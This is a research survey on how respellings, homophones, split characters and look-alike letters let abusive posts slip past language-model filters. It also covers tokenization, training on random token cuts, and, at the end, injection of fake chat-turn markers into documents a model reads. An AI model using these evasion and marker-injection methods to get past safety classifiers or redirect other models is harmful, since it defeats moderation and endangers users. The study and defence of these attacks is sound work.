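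Social media users have recently gone back to the older style of writing without dots. Rom and Bar (2021) reported in *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models* that they did this mainly to stop filters from classifying their posts as offensive. Most native speakers could apparently still understand the posts. Some words become identical, such as نجار ("carpenter") and بحار ("seas"), or حبوب ("cereal") and جنوب ("south"), but the rest of the sentence usually shows which one is meant. When Rom and Bar removed the dots from a language model's vocabulary of 30,000 words and word parts, about 20% of the entries became identical to others.

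Writing Arabic in Latin letters gives people far more freedom, because there is no standard spelling. This style, often called Arabizi, became common when early phones did not properly support Arabic script. It uses digits for sounds that English and French lack. Some digits are used because they look like the Arabic letter, such as 3 for ع and 7 for ح. The letter خ is ح with a dot added, so some people write it as 7 with an apostrophe. Others write it as "kh" or 5, as *Automatic Arabic Dialect Identification Systems for Written Texts* (2020) shows. The 5 may come from khamsa, the Arabic for "five", which begins with that sound.

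Vowels add more variants. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) lists 7abibi, 7bbi, 7abebe and 7bibi as spellings of the word for "my love". It also cites an earlier study that found 69 spellings of inshallah ("God willing") in Algerian online comments. One spelling can also stand for several words, as with "matar", which can mean "airport" or "rain". A program that converts Arabizi back to Arabic script therefore has to choose between many candidates. *Hybrid approach for transliteration of Algerian arabizi* (2018) describes conversion rules that produced 16 candidates for "hiati" ("my life") and 32 for another short word.

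But people follow habits when they choose among these spellings. The Algerian comments used "ch" roughly ten times as often as "sh" for the same letter. Keleg and colleagues found similar regularities within each of the five national dialects they studied, and Arabic speakers could generally recognise spellings from their own dialect. These habits would help a filter trained on the right dialect, just as they help readers, but they might mislead a filter trained on another.

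Arabizi is also poor evidence that someone is hiding something. Keleg and colleagues surveyed 189 Arabic speakers, many of whom said it was faster to type or saved them from switching keyboards. The sample came largely from researchers' networks and social media, so it does not represent Arabic speakers in general. But their reasons show why a filter should not treat Latin letters in an Arabic message as suspicious.

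### English respellings and look-alike letters

English spelling is irregular enough that readers easily understand "krazy" or "phunny". But these respellings usually aren't in a dictionary, so software can at least flag them as unusual. A Chinese homophone spelling consists of real characters, and the whole phrase may make sense, as "river crab" does. English also has whole-word homophones, but fewer than Mandarin because it has many more distinct syllables.

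Substituting lookalike letters from another alphabet avoids the oddness, at least to the eye. Each of the five letters in "scope" has a Cyrillic lookalike, so a writer can mix the two alphabets to make 2⁵ = 32 strings that look like the same word. This is far fewer than the 22,201 spellings of yìyì, but readers can understand all 32 without decoding anything. The number of lookalikes a word has depends on which other alphabets resemble its own. Unicode normalisation, which converts some variant characters to a standard form, does not convert Cyrillic letters to their Latin lookalikes.

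Foreign letters can also be conspicuous on purpose. *Keetai Meeru* (Okuyama, 2009), a study of young people's phone messages in Japan, describes a style called gal-moji that mixes in Roman, Greek and Cyrillic letters, such as ψ and Д. Messages in this style looked like code, but the wordplay in young people's messages more generally was often meant to be funny or friendly.

### Permitted variants and training data

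A filter's performance depends on the text it was trained on as well as on how many spellings the writing system allows. A filter may cope with a highly ambiguous script that is common in its training data but miss a simple change that never appears there. Filters therefore don't necessarily perform worst in the languages with the most possible spellings.

Rom and Bar used dotless Arabic to test CAMeLBERT, a language model trained on ordinary Arabic, which they had adapted to pick out names in text. It scored 81 out of 100 on normal text and 9 on the same text without dots. They then removed the dots from the model's vocabulary, so that it could match the altered words to entries it already had. Its score on the dotless text rose to 73 with no further training. Most of the original drop therefore happened because the model didn't recognise the letter shapes, and only a smaller part could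 have come from the ambiguity that remained.

Alomari and colleagues trained models on dotless text from the start. The models performed competitively on tasks such as sentiment analysis, news classification and translation. They still did well when the researchers assigned the letters to the 19 shapes at random, which would make the text unreadable to an Arabic speaker. A trained model can therefore handle a script that people cannot read. The tasks did not include detecting abuse, but they required the models to recover a good deal of meaning.

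The Japanese results let us compare both influences. Mibayashi and colleagues asked models to give the reading of words containing kanji with either one possible reading or several. These are some of their scores:

| Model | One possible reading | Several possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B (multilingual) | 47% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B (Japanese) | 82% | 51% |
| llm-jp-3-13b (Japanese) | 90% | 56% |
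| GPT-4o | 96% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 97% |

Every model did worse when a kanji had several readings, so the script's ambiguity makes the task harder. But scores also varied widely between models given the same words, and GPT-5, released in 2025, had almost no trouble with the extra readings. Mibayashi and colleagues suggest that the amount of Japanese training data may explain why the multilingual model did badly even on kanji with only one reading. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data.

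A model can give a word's reading correctly and still fail to use it in another task. llm-jp-3-13b gave the correct reading for 90% of the single-reading words, but picked the correct rhyme from four options only 28% of the time, close to chance. A filter built on such a model might fail to connect a disguised word with the blocked word it sounds like, even if it can give the disguised word's reading.

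A model can also be trained on plenty of text in a language but little that is disguised. CAMeLBERT was trained on plenty of Arabic, but its vocabulary came from text with dots. Lee and colleagues likewise say that current models do poorly on disguised Korean because their training lacked such examples. Yang and colleagues found that Chinese models were not clearly better than American ones at detecting disguised abuse in Chinese, although the Chinese models were presumably trained on more Chinese text. To find out which script is hardest for filters, researchers would need to train similar models on comparable amounts of ordinary and disguised text in each language. None of these studies did that, so a low score in one language could be due to its script, the model's training or both.

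## How well do language models recognise disguised words?

In one large test, researchers replaced the insults in abusive Chinese posts with homophones. Native speakers could still read the posts easily, but language models released up to early 2025 missed about half of them. Some models from 2026 recognise split characters and look-alikes very well, while others still make many mistakes. Researchers can train a model to catch more disguised abuse, but it may then flag many harmless posts as well. When abuse is rare, these false flags can outnumber the correct ones.

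### Eight disguises and nine models

The large test is CNTP, the set of disguised posts that Yang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate for readability. The researchers began with 2,533 toxic and 2,696 harmless sentences from Chinese social media. GPT-4o-mini picked out the toxic words, and human annotators judged it correct in 98.6% of cases. The researchers then disguised those words in eight ways and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. After removing the least readable results, they had 20,087 disguised sentences.

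Nine models from American and Chinese developers had to judge whether each sentence was toxic, answering 1 or 0 and quoting the toxic part. The table gives their detection rates when the prompt was in Chinese, starting with the disguises that people found easiest to read.

| Change | Readability (1 to 5) | o3-mini | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not rated | 92% | 86% |
| Traditional characters | 4.5 | 92% | 90% |
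| Full pinyin | 4.4 | 81% | 79% |
| Homophones | 4.2 | 49% | 51% |
| Emoji | 3.9 | 71% | 74% |
| Changed order | 3.8 | 76% | 77% |
| Look-alike characters | 3.7 | 68% | 69% |
| Split characters | 3.5 | 67% | 69% |
| Pinyin initials | 3.5 | 57% | 57% |

For most of the disguises, the easier people found the text, the more often models detected the abuse. Homophones are the exception. People rated them 4.2 out of 5 for ease, but o3-mini's detection rate fell from 91.78% to 48.56%, and eight of the nine models did worse on homophones than on any other disguise. A person can recover the original insult by sounding out the sentence, but a model that receives only text gets an unrelated character, which it can connect to the original only if it has learned that the two sound alike.

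o3-mini works through a problem before it answers, yet it did no better on homophones than GPT-4o, which answers directly. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from reasoning, but reasoning clearly wasn't enough to solve the problem.

Writing the insult in traditional characters hardly disguised it. Seven of the nine models detected more abuse in these sentences than in the unchanged ones, and GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 81% to 94%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the change makes models more sensitive to harmful content, possibly because the insult stood out from the simplified characters around it.

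The models also differed a good deal. Qwen-turbo, from the Chinese company Alibaba, detected 86% of the disguised abuse on average and 68% of the homophones, while DeepSeek-V3 detected 60% and 39%. But the researchers published false alarm rates for only two of the nine models, not including Qwen-turbo. It may have been better at recognising disguised abuse, or it may have been more likely to call any sentence toxic.

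### Prompts and pronunciation hints

The language of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Yang and colleagues translated their prompt into English, GPT-4o's average detection rate on disguised text fell from 73% to 44%, and its rate on homophones fell from 49% to 21%. Its rate on undisguised sentences fell by only four points, so an operator who tested an English prompt on plain Chinese posts would have seen little wrong with it. Other models were steadier, and GLM-4-Air averaged between 73% and 74% with either prompt.

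Changing the length of the Chinese prompt also had a large effect. Qwen-turbo's score on homophones fell from 68% to 26% with a shorter version and to 37% with a longer one. Yang and colleagues saw these results as support for their original wording. However, they didn't report how many harmless sentences each version flagged, so the original prompt might have scored higher partly because it made the model more likely to flag any sentence. The longer version also included sample judgements that showed only undisguised abuse, and these could have steered the model towards open insults.

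Xiao, Hu and colleagues had already found in *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) that GPT-4o did better with Chinese prompts. They used 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced about 30% of the characters with homophones or emoji. Where they could, they chose harmless sentences with the same swear words as the offensive sentences, so a model couldn't succeed just by spotting swear words.

They scored the models with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the detection rate):

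F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, giving more weight to the lower figure, so a model with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.64 rather than the ordinary average of 0.70. Xiao and colleagues calculated one F1 score for offensive sentences and another for harmless ones, then averaged the two. With Chinese prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.796 on plain text, 0.754 on emoji and 0.727 on homophones. Matching against a list of offensive words scored 0.300 on plain text, because it wrongly flagged harmless sentences containing swear words, and 0.003 on homophones, where it found almost no matches.

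Xiao and colleagues added pinyin to the text to see whether showing models the pronunciation would help them with homophones. GPT-4o's score on homophones rose slightly, from 0.727 to 0.741, but its score on plain text fell from 0.796 to 0.763. The three smaller models gained nothing on homophones, and did slightly worse with Chinese prompts. Xiao and colleagues concluded that pinyin made every model worse on homophones, even though GPT-4o's score improved.

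These results make sense if the pinyin hint helps only when the characters are misleading. In plain text the characters already identify the word, and pinyin is less precise because many words share a pronunciation. The gain for GPT-4o was small, though, and could be due to chance.

### Newer models

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though even these are no longer the newest.

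The test covers two visual disguises. One splits a character into its parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口. The other replaces the parts with similar shapes from another script, so that 加 becomes the Japanese katakana カロ. Two annotators who saw 572 altered characters without any context named the original 99% of the time, so a model that fails on these characters is missing something that people can easily see.

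Wang and colleagues took 980 texts from three earlier collections, one of which was CNTP. They labelled each text as hostile to a group, abusive, benign or too unclear to judge, then compared each model's answers on the disguised and original versions. Across 176,916 comparisons, the share of harmful texts that models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points with the disguises, and the share of harmless or unclear texts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points.

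The models kept 75.7% of the answers they had got right on the original texts. They also corrected some of their earlier mistakes, so overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points. Some answers might have changed even on the original texts, since models don't always answer the same question the same way twice.

The models also varied widely around the average. The next table shows how many of their correct answers some models kept when the researchers disguised as much of each text as they could.

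| Model | Split characters | Shapes from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 92% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 63% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52% | 43% |

These figures come from a smaller set of 157 texts, so a gap of a few points means little, but the difference between Gemini and Intern is far too large to dismiss. Gemini's result shows that a general-purpose model can read split characters almost as well as plain text, though the rest of the table shows that not all recent models can.

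A warning in the prompt that the text might be disguised helped only slightly. For split characters, models kept an average of 84.6% of their correct answers with the warning, up from 83.6% without it. Giving the text as a picture to models that could read images often worsened their results on split characters, but usually improved them on shapes from other scripts. The improvement suggests that part of the difficulty with foreign symbols comes from how models receive text, not from the shapes themselves.

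Wang and colleagues also asked each model to copy the visible text, write out the intended message and then judge whether it was abusive, so that they could find the first step that went wrong. In 25% of cases the model copied the text badly. In 12% it copied the text well enough but recovered the wrong message, and in another 33% it recovered the message well enough but gave the wrong label. Many of these labelling errors probably have little to do with disguises, because the models agreed with the official labels on only about half of the original texts. The human annotators often disagreed with each other about the labels too.

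The study did not measure the effect of adding homophones, the change that caused the most trouble in CNTP. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with coded restaurant reviews and GPT-5 with ambiguous Japanese characters, which suggests that newer models have improved here. But the reviews were mostly mild complaints and the Japanese words were ordinary, so neither result shows how many homophone insults a 2026 model would catch.

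### Recognising a pun and understanding it

A model can give the right answer about a disguised sentence without working out what the sentence means. Puns are useful for studying this because researchers can remove the second meaning and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

Some puns use one word with two meanings, as in "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest", an example from *A Survey of Pun Generation*. Others depend on sound, as in "I bought a boat because it was for sail". In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) tested seven models on both kinds. On an established collection, GPT-4o separated puns from other sentences with an F1 score of up to 0.93.

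That collection was easier than it looked because many of its puns follow familiar patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". Of the 173 test sentences that used one of six common patterns, 171 were puns, so a model could do well on them by recognising the pattern alone.

Zangari and Marcuzzo therefore built a set of 1,200 sentences in which each pattern appeared equally often with and without a pun. One pair was "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" and "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic". GPT-4o now found a larger share of the puns, 88%, but its precision fell from 98% to 80%. It labelled more ordinary sentences as puns because they were built like puns.

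In a second test, the researchers replaced the punning word in 200 puns, so that none was still a proper pun. For example, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" plays on "drag on". They replaced "dragon" in turn with "wyvern" (a similar creature), "prolong" (a synonym of the hidden meaning), "brag gone" (a similar sound) and "tick" (a random word). GPT-4o correctly rejected only 33% of the versions with a similar sound. All the models did much better on random sentences that had never been puns, rejecting at least about 80%.

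The models may have accepted the sound-alikes because they were repairing the pun, as Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest. A person might also hear "brag gone" as a botched "drag on", and a filter that is supposed to recognise misspelled words should make that kind of connection. This explanation works less well for "prolong", which states the hidden meaning openly and leaves no wordplay to repair. GPT-4o still accepted 41% of the sentences of that type.

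The researchers also hired five native English speakers to examine the explanations that three models gave for 80 wrong answers each. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80 answers, the rest of the sentence did not support one of the meanings it proposed. In 50, it claimed a play on two words that were not similar enough in sound or spelling. It gave a word the wrong meaning in only nine. So GPT-4o usually got the meanings of words right, but often misjudged whether two words sounded alike or whether a second meaning fitted the sentence, and a filter must judge both correctly to decode a homophone.

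*Words at Play* (2026) found that most audio models missed many spoken puns, though GPT-4o's audio version and Gemini 2.0 Flash were among the exceptions. Models explained the wordplay much better when it used exact homophones than when the words sounded only roughly alike. A four-letter English word has, on average, about ten others that differ from it by a single sound, so a near match leaves more possibilities to choose from.

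Models can also label abuse correctly for the wrong reasons. Xiao and colleagues describe a disguised post that GPT-4o correctly called offensive. Part of its explanation was that the post mentioned domestic violence disrespectfully. A native speaker found no mention of domestic violence and read the post as an insult to a woman the writer had reported. A benchmark that scored only labels would have counted GPT-4o's answer as correct.

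In another case, GPT-4o interpreted the Chinese name of a chocolate egg with a toy inside as a harmless joke about toys, but the post used it as a slur for overweight women. The word was not a homophone, so the model could have recognised the slur only from prior exposure to it or from the context.

### Better detection, more false alarms

The gap between correct labels and correct interpretations became much more serious when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it a little further) on ten examples from CNTP. Its detection rate on split characters rose from 59.01% to 98.13%, but its false alarm rate on harmless sentences also rose, from 2.71% to 30.59%.

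The fine-tuned model flagged some harmless posts. In one, the writer admired somebody for running five kilometres a day and joked that their own leg would break, using emoji for some of the words. The model labelled the emoji offensive, apparently because it had learned to associate odd-looking text with abuse. Yang and colleagues call this overcorrection.

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are toxic and disguised with split characters. The original model would catch about 590 of the toxic messages (59.01%) and wrongly flag 2,683 of the 99,000 harmless ones (2.71%). After fine-tuning, it would catch 981 toxic messages and wrongly flag 30,284 harmless ones.

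Yang and colleagues also tried two methods that only changed the prompt. In one, they added ten worked examples for each kind of disguise. In the other, they told the model to restore any disguised words before judging the sentence. The table applies all the results to the same 100,000 messages.

| Method | Toxic messages caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
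| Original model | 590 | 2,683 | 18% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 871 | 3,950 | 18% |
| Restore, then judge | 973 | 3,119 | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples | 981 | 30,284 | 3% |

The fine-tuned model catches 391 more toxic messages than the original, but it also raises 27,601 more false alarms, or about 71 for each extra catch. A moderator would need to read roughly 32 flagged messages to find a toxic one, compared with five or six before. If the platform acted on the flags automatically, it would punish nearly a third of its harmless users.

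The result depends on how common the abuse is. If 10,000 of the 100,000 messages were toxic, 26% of the fine-tuned model's flags would be correct instead of 3%. The original model would still do better, at 71%. But fine-tuning might be worth it for a platform that only wanted to select posts for a closer check, because the fine-tuned model would miss very few toxic messages.

Using 40 examples instead of ten did not help, as the false alarm rate was still 31.33%. Native speakers who checked a sample of the fine-tuned model's answers found that it had misinterpreted 74% of the split characters. This fell to 48% when the model restored the words first. The percentages suggest that the speakers checked only about 30 answers for each disguise, so the figures are rough. They still support the view that fine-tuning had taught the model to flag disguises without interpreting them.

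The original model's false alarm rate of 2.71% may be unreliable. Yang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini, but the detection and false alarm rates they give would produce an F1 of roughly 0.8 or more, and they don't explain the difference. If 0.60 is right, the original model's false alarm rate may have been much higher than 2.71%, in which case fine-tuning did less damage than it seems.

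### Training on thousands of Korean examples

Training worked much better in a Korean study. Lee and colleagues used their KOTOX dataset to train two versions of each of three small classifiers, one on plain sentences and one on disguised sentences, and then tested both versions on both kinds of text. The scores are F1 multiplied by 100.

| Classifier | Training text | Score on plain text | Score on disguised text |
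|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | Plain | 95.06 | 53.66 |
| XLM-R | Disguised | 96.30 | 89.57 |
| RoBERTa | Plain | 91.86 | 69.98 |
| RoBERTa | Disguised | 92.02 | 84.97 |
| HateBERT | Plain | 76.69 | 65.88 |
| HateBERT | Disguised | 77.19 | 71.65 |

XLM-R, a multilingual model, gained the most from training on disguised text. When Lee and colleagues trained it on plain text, it was excellent on plain text but poor on disguised text. Training on disguised text removed most of that gap without lowering its score on plain text.

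The XLM-R scores for plain training may be unreliable. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report an average of 95.06 with a standard deviation of 47.56. Three scores that cannot exceed 100 cannot vary that much around such a high average, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. The RoBERTa results show the same pattern without this problem. RoBERTa's score dropped by 22 points on disguised text after plain training, but by only seven after training on KOTOX.

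Lee and colleagues do not give false alarm rates, but an upper limit can be calculated from the F1 scores. For a given F1, a classifier's false alarm rate is highest if it catches every toxic sentence. Because half of the test sentences were toxic, that rate is 2/F1 − 2. XLM-R's F1 of 0.963 on plain sentences gives 0.077, so it wrongly flagged at most about 8% of the plain neutral sentences, far below the 31% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. On disguised neutral sentences, XLM-R's limit is about 23%.

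One possible reason training worked so much better here is the number of examples. KOTOX has 5,505 pairs of sentences for training, while Yang and colleagues used between ten and 40 examples. With thousands of sentences, a classifier has a chance to learn how particular disguises work, whereas ten examples can do little more than change how readily a model flags text.

Another possible reason is that KOTOX includes disguised harmless text. Each pair has one toxic and one neutral sentence, and the researchers applied the same kinds of disguise to both. A classifier that flagged every disguised sentence would be wrong half the time in training, so it has to learn some other way to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues describe their prompt examples as disguised toxic sentences and don't mention any disguised harmless ones in their fine-tuning data. If there were none, the model could have classified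 every disguised training example correctly by labelling them all toxic.

The disguised neutral sentences seem more likely to explain the low false alarm rate, because they penalise the mistake that GPT-4o-mini made. The large number of examples probably helped more with detecting disguised abuse. But the two studies also used different languages, disguises and kinds of model, so this is only a judgement. Training one model on the same number of sentences with and without disguised neutral text would be a fair test.

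KOTOX was also a fairly easy test in one respect. The same program disguised the training and test sentences using the same 17 rules, so the classifiers had been trained on every type of disguise in the test. People who want to get past a filter can invent new types, and the scores are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would handle those.

Some disguises remained harder than others even after training. HateBERT did best on sentences with changes based on sound, misclassifying 27% of them, and worst on those with added symbols or emoji, misclassifying 36%. In CNTP, by contrast, homophones were the hardest disguise. The difference may come from the scripts, since a Korean respelling usually keeps many of the original letters while a Chinese homophone replaces the whole character. It may also come from training, since HateBERT was trained on disguised text and the models in the main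 CNTP test were not. An operator therefore has to test each language separately to find out which disguises are hardest to catch.

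## Why does splitting text into tokens matter?

Most language models receive text as numbers instead of letters. A separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number. The model then looks up a list of values, called an embedding, for each number and works from those. Changing one letter can change several of the numbers, so a classifier may receive a very different input even though a person sees almost the same word.

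### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

A tokenizer can only use the pieces in its vocabulary, a fixed list that developers usually build from a large collection of text. A common method is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece, until the list reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the collection consists of "river" ten times, "her" eight times, "rival" four times and "rip" three times. The letters e and r occur together 18 times, more than any other pair, so the first new piece is "er". The next is "ri", which occurs 17 times. Then "ri" and "v" join to make "riv" (14 times), and "riv" and "er" join to make "river" (ten times). After these four joins, the most common word, "river", is a single piece, while "rival" is still split into "riv", "a" and "l".

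Other methods include WordPiece, which joins the pieces that make the training text most probable, and Unigram, which starts with a large set of candidates and removes the least useful. Many tokenizers also split text at spaces first, so they can never make "New York" one token.

A tokenizer's vocabulary also depends on the text it was built from. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tokenizer built from web pages is more likely to have a single token for the typo "teh" than one built from carefully edited text. For the same reason, a tokenizer built after "unalive" became popular might store the word as one token, while an older one would have to split it into several.

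### Cutting "river" and "ryver"

To keep the example small, take a vocabulary with the single letters r, i, v and e, plus "riv", "er" and "river". It allows five ways to cut the word "river":

- river
- riv + er
- riv + e + r
- r + i + v + er
- r + i + v + e + r

Keeping the intermediate piece "ri" would add two more ways to split "river". A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way every time, and researchers call that split the canonical segmentation. One simple rule is to work from left to right and always take the longest piece that fits. Under this rule, "river" becomes a single token.

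If we add the letter y to the vocabulary, the rule splits "ryver" into r + y + v + er, because no piece in the vocabulary begins with "ry". Only "er" is longer than one letter.

When "river" is misspelled as "ryver", a person sees four of the five letters unchanged, but the model receives four tokens instead of one, and none of them is the token for "river". If "river" were an insult, a classifier might have learned from thousands of examples to connect that token with abuse. The pieces of "ryver" also appear in many harmless words, so the classifier would have to learn separately what they mean in this order. It can, but probably from far fewer examples.

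Spacing can have the same effect. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). After a small spacing error, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The third piece, "ay", is also the Turkish word for "moon".

### How much the choice of tokenizer matters

When models differ in size and training data as well as in tokenizer, it is hard to tell which mistakes the tokenizer causes. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design and text sources but different tokenizers. They asked the models easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers then altered the questions with typos, missing accents, look-alike letters and other changes that people could still read.

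The researchers measured the share of its original accuracy that each model lost:

loss = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

The average loss was 24%, so a model that got 80% of the original questions right would get about 61% of the altered ones. Individual tokenizers averaged losses from 17% to 27%. The range was wider on English spelling and grammar errors, from 4% for ByT5, which works with single bytes, to 18% for Tekken, a tokenizer from the company Mistral.

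TokenMonster had the best average robustness, though its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and was built for English. It looks ahead and revises its cuts instead of always taking the first good match. It also tends to cut a word the same way wherever it appears, while many other tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains the result. But the TokenMonster model did worse on the original questions.

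Making the models larger helped little. Versions with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%, respectively. The best commercial models may do much better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro could read split Chinese characters almost as well as plain text. Tokenization makes respellings harder to interpret, but a model with enough training can evidently overcome much of that difficulty.

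### When two models receive different tokens

A filter and the chat model behind it often come from different developers and use different tokenizers, so they may receive the same text as different tokens. One tokenizer may split "1337" into "133" and "7", while another splits it into four digits. A tokenizer that had the pieces "ry" and "ver" would split "ryver" into two tokens instead of four. One model might therefore recognise a respelling that the other misses, so a filter's failure to interpret a string doesn't show that the chat model will fail too.

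Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured this mismatch between two safety classifiers, a small one based on the model DeBERTa and Meta's much larger Llama Guard 3. Leong generated 100 random sequences of DeBERTa tokens and split the same text with Llama Guard's tokenizer, which produced 1.73 times as many tokens on average, so a sequence of 20 tokens became about 35.

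The mismatch on ordinary text is probably smaller than this figure. Leong built the sequences from DeBERTa's tokens, which gives DeBERTa's tokenizer an advantage. Starting with random Llama Guard tokens might have produced the opposite result.

Leong suggests that the mismatch between the tokenizers could make it harder for one altered text to mislead both classifiers, because an edit that changes a single token for one classifier may move several token boundaries for the other. Leong did not test this, and the two classifiers also differ in size, design and training, any of which could have the same effect. A fair test would need classifiers that differ only in their tokenizers, as the TokSuite models do.

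### Training on random cuts

When a person types "river" into a chat window, the tokenizer determines which of the five possible splits the model receives. Software that sends tokens directly to a model can use any of them, and earlier research has found that unusual splits can weaken a model's safety training even when the text stays the same. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make models less sensitive to how text is split by varying the splits at random during training.

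They began with an existing method called StochasTok, which repeatedly picks a token at random and replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same text. A setting controls the number of splits. At 0.1, a passage of 100 tokens gets ten splits, and at 1 it gets 100.

StochasTok cannot reach every segmentation, because each step must split one known piece into two others. In the small vocabulary above, it can split "river" into "riv" and "er", and then "er" into letters. But it cannot split "riv", since neither "ri" nor "iv" is on the list. It reaches only three of the five segmentations, and it produces some more often than others.

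Steger and colleagues designed two alternatives. StochasTok-Uni keeps the same pattern of how many splits each token receives, but makes every way of placing those splits equally likely. Uniform-K chooses with equal probability among all segmentations of the whole input that have a given number of splits, including those with pieces that cross the usual token boundaries.

The main test used Language Game, a set of questions about spelling. One question is which of the words "no", "hard", "by" and "happen" ends in "o". The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 10,000 such questions. For the new methods, they split each question into tokens in ten random ways. They then tested the model with the canonical split and with splits drawn uniformly from all possible ones. The table shows the results for the lightest training setting, 0.1.

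| Training method | Accuracy with canonical cut | Change with random cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical cuts only | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok-Uni | 94.8% | −8.8 points |
| Uniform-K | 93.8% | −4.8 points |

Raising the setting to 0.5 reduced the loss to less than one point for all three random methods. Accuracy with the canonical tokenization stayed within about two points of the original, so the extra robustness reduced accuracy little or not at all on this task.

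A much harsher test used a search program that repeatedly tried small changes to how the text was split and kept the split that most favoured a wrong answer. The canonically trained model fell from 94% to 6.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the search selected for wrong answers. A model trained with Uniform-K still scored 69.6%, though it missed many questions it would normally answer correctly. The search examined only some of the possible splits, so the worst case could be lower.

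Even without further training, the score of a Llama model with eight billion parameters on the worst cuts rose from 18.8% to about 50% when the five worked examples in its prompt had random cuts instead of canonical ones.

These tests changed how the program cut the text but kept the spelling the same. To learn more about respellings, Steger and colleagues gave the TokSuite questions to a model with only 50 million parameters, which they had trained from scratch on random cuts. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 41% on keyboard errors and from 35% to 50% on historical spellings, but fell from 59% to 41% on contractions. Its overall score dropped from 37.5% to 36.2%. These results are only weak evidence that training on random cuts helps with some respellings, because the model was so small and did little better than guessing, and each category apparently had only about 40 questions.

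### What the robustness theorem guarantees

Steger and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's output can move when the cut changes. The theorem covers a simplified model with a single transformer layer, the basic building block of current language models. It assumes that the embeddings stay within fixed bounds and that the model's activation functions never magnify a difference between two inputs. If two segmentations differ in at most k tokens, the output can change by no more than

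γ = √2 × ‖W‖ × (d / (d − 1))² × C₁ × C₂ × √k

W is the table of embeddings, ‖W‖ measures how much W can magnify a difference, and d is the number of values in each embedding. C₁ and C₂ depend on the weights in the rest of the model.

The proof represents each token as a column of zeros with a single 1 marking which token it is. Replacing one token with another changes its column by a distance of √2, so k replacements change the whole input by at most √(2k). The embedding table can magnify this change by up to ‖W‖, and the remaining layers can magnify it by up to the other factors. Raising k from 4 to 16 therefore doubles the limit.

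This guarantee keeps the output from moving far when γ is small, but the answer can still change if two options were almost tied. The formula has no term for the training method, so random cuts would lower the limit only if they led to smaller weights, and the theorem does not show that they do.

A more basic problem is that the proof treats changes as one-for-one exchanges. Cutting "river" into "riv" and "er" adds a token and shifts every later token by one place, so a single split near the start of a sentence could change almost every column. The proof would need another step to cover the splits used in the experiments.

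The experiments are better evidence for the method. Steger and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of 1,000 common words, each split in 50 random ways. After training on random splits, the representations of each word were closer together, especially in the later layers. This fits the idea that the model had learned to treat different splits as the same word.

### Message text or control marker?

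A tokenizer can also create a double reading without any respelling. A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, in which reserved tokens mark where the user's turn begins, where an answer ends or where a tool's output starts. Developers who publish a model also publish a spelling in ordinary characters for each of these markers.

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot to proofread a tutorial that quotes the marker for a new user turn. A standard tokenizer converts the quoted marker into the same number that the chat software uses to begin a real turn, so the model can't reliably tell the two apart. Someone could abuse this by writing false turn markers into a document that the model will read.

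In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) checked the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models. All of them converted marker text in a message into reserved tokens. The usual remedy is a setting that makes the tokenizer treat markers as plain text, but 56.6% remained vulnerable with it on. The setting covers only markers that developers have labelled as special, and many had not labelled their markers for tool use and reasoning.

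In the proposed solution, the chat software writes the reserved numbers for real boundaries directly, while message text goes through a copy of the tokenizer without the table that links marker spellings to those numbers. Yang and colleagues call the markers nameless because they have numbers but no spellings. As a result, no message text can produce one.

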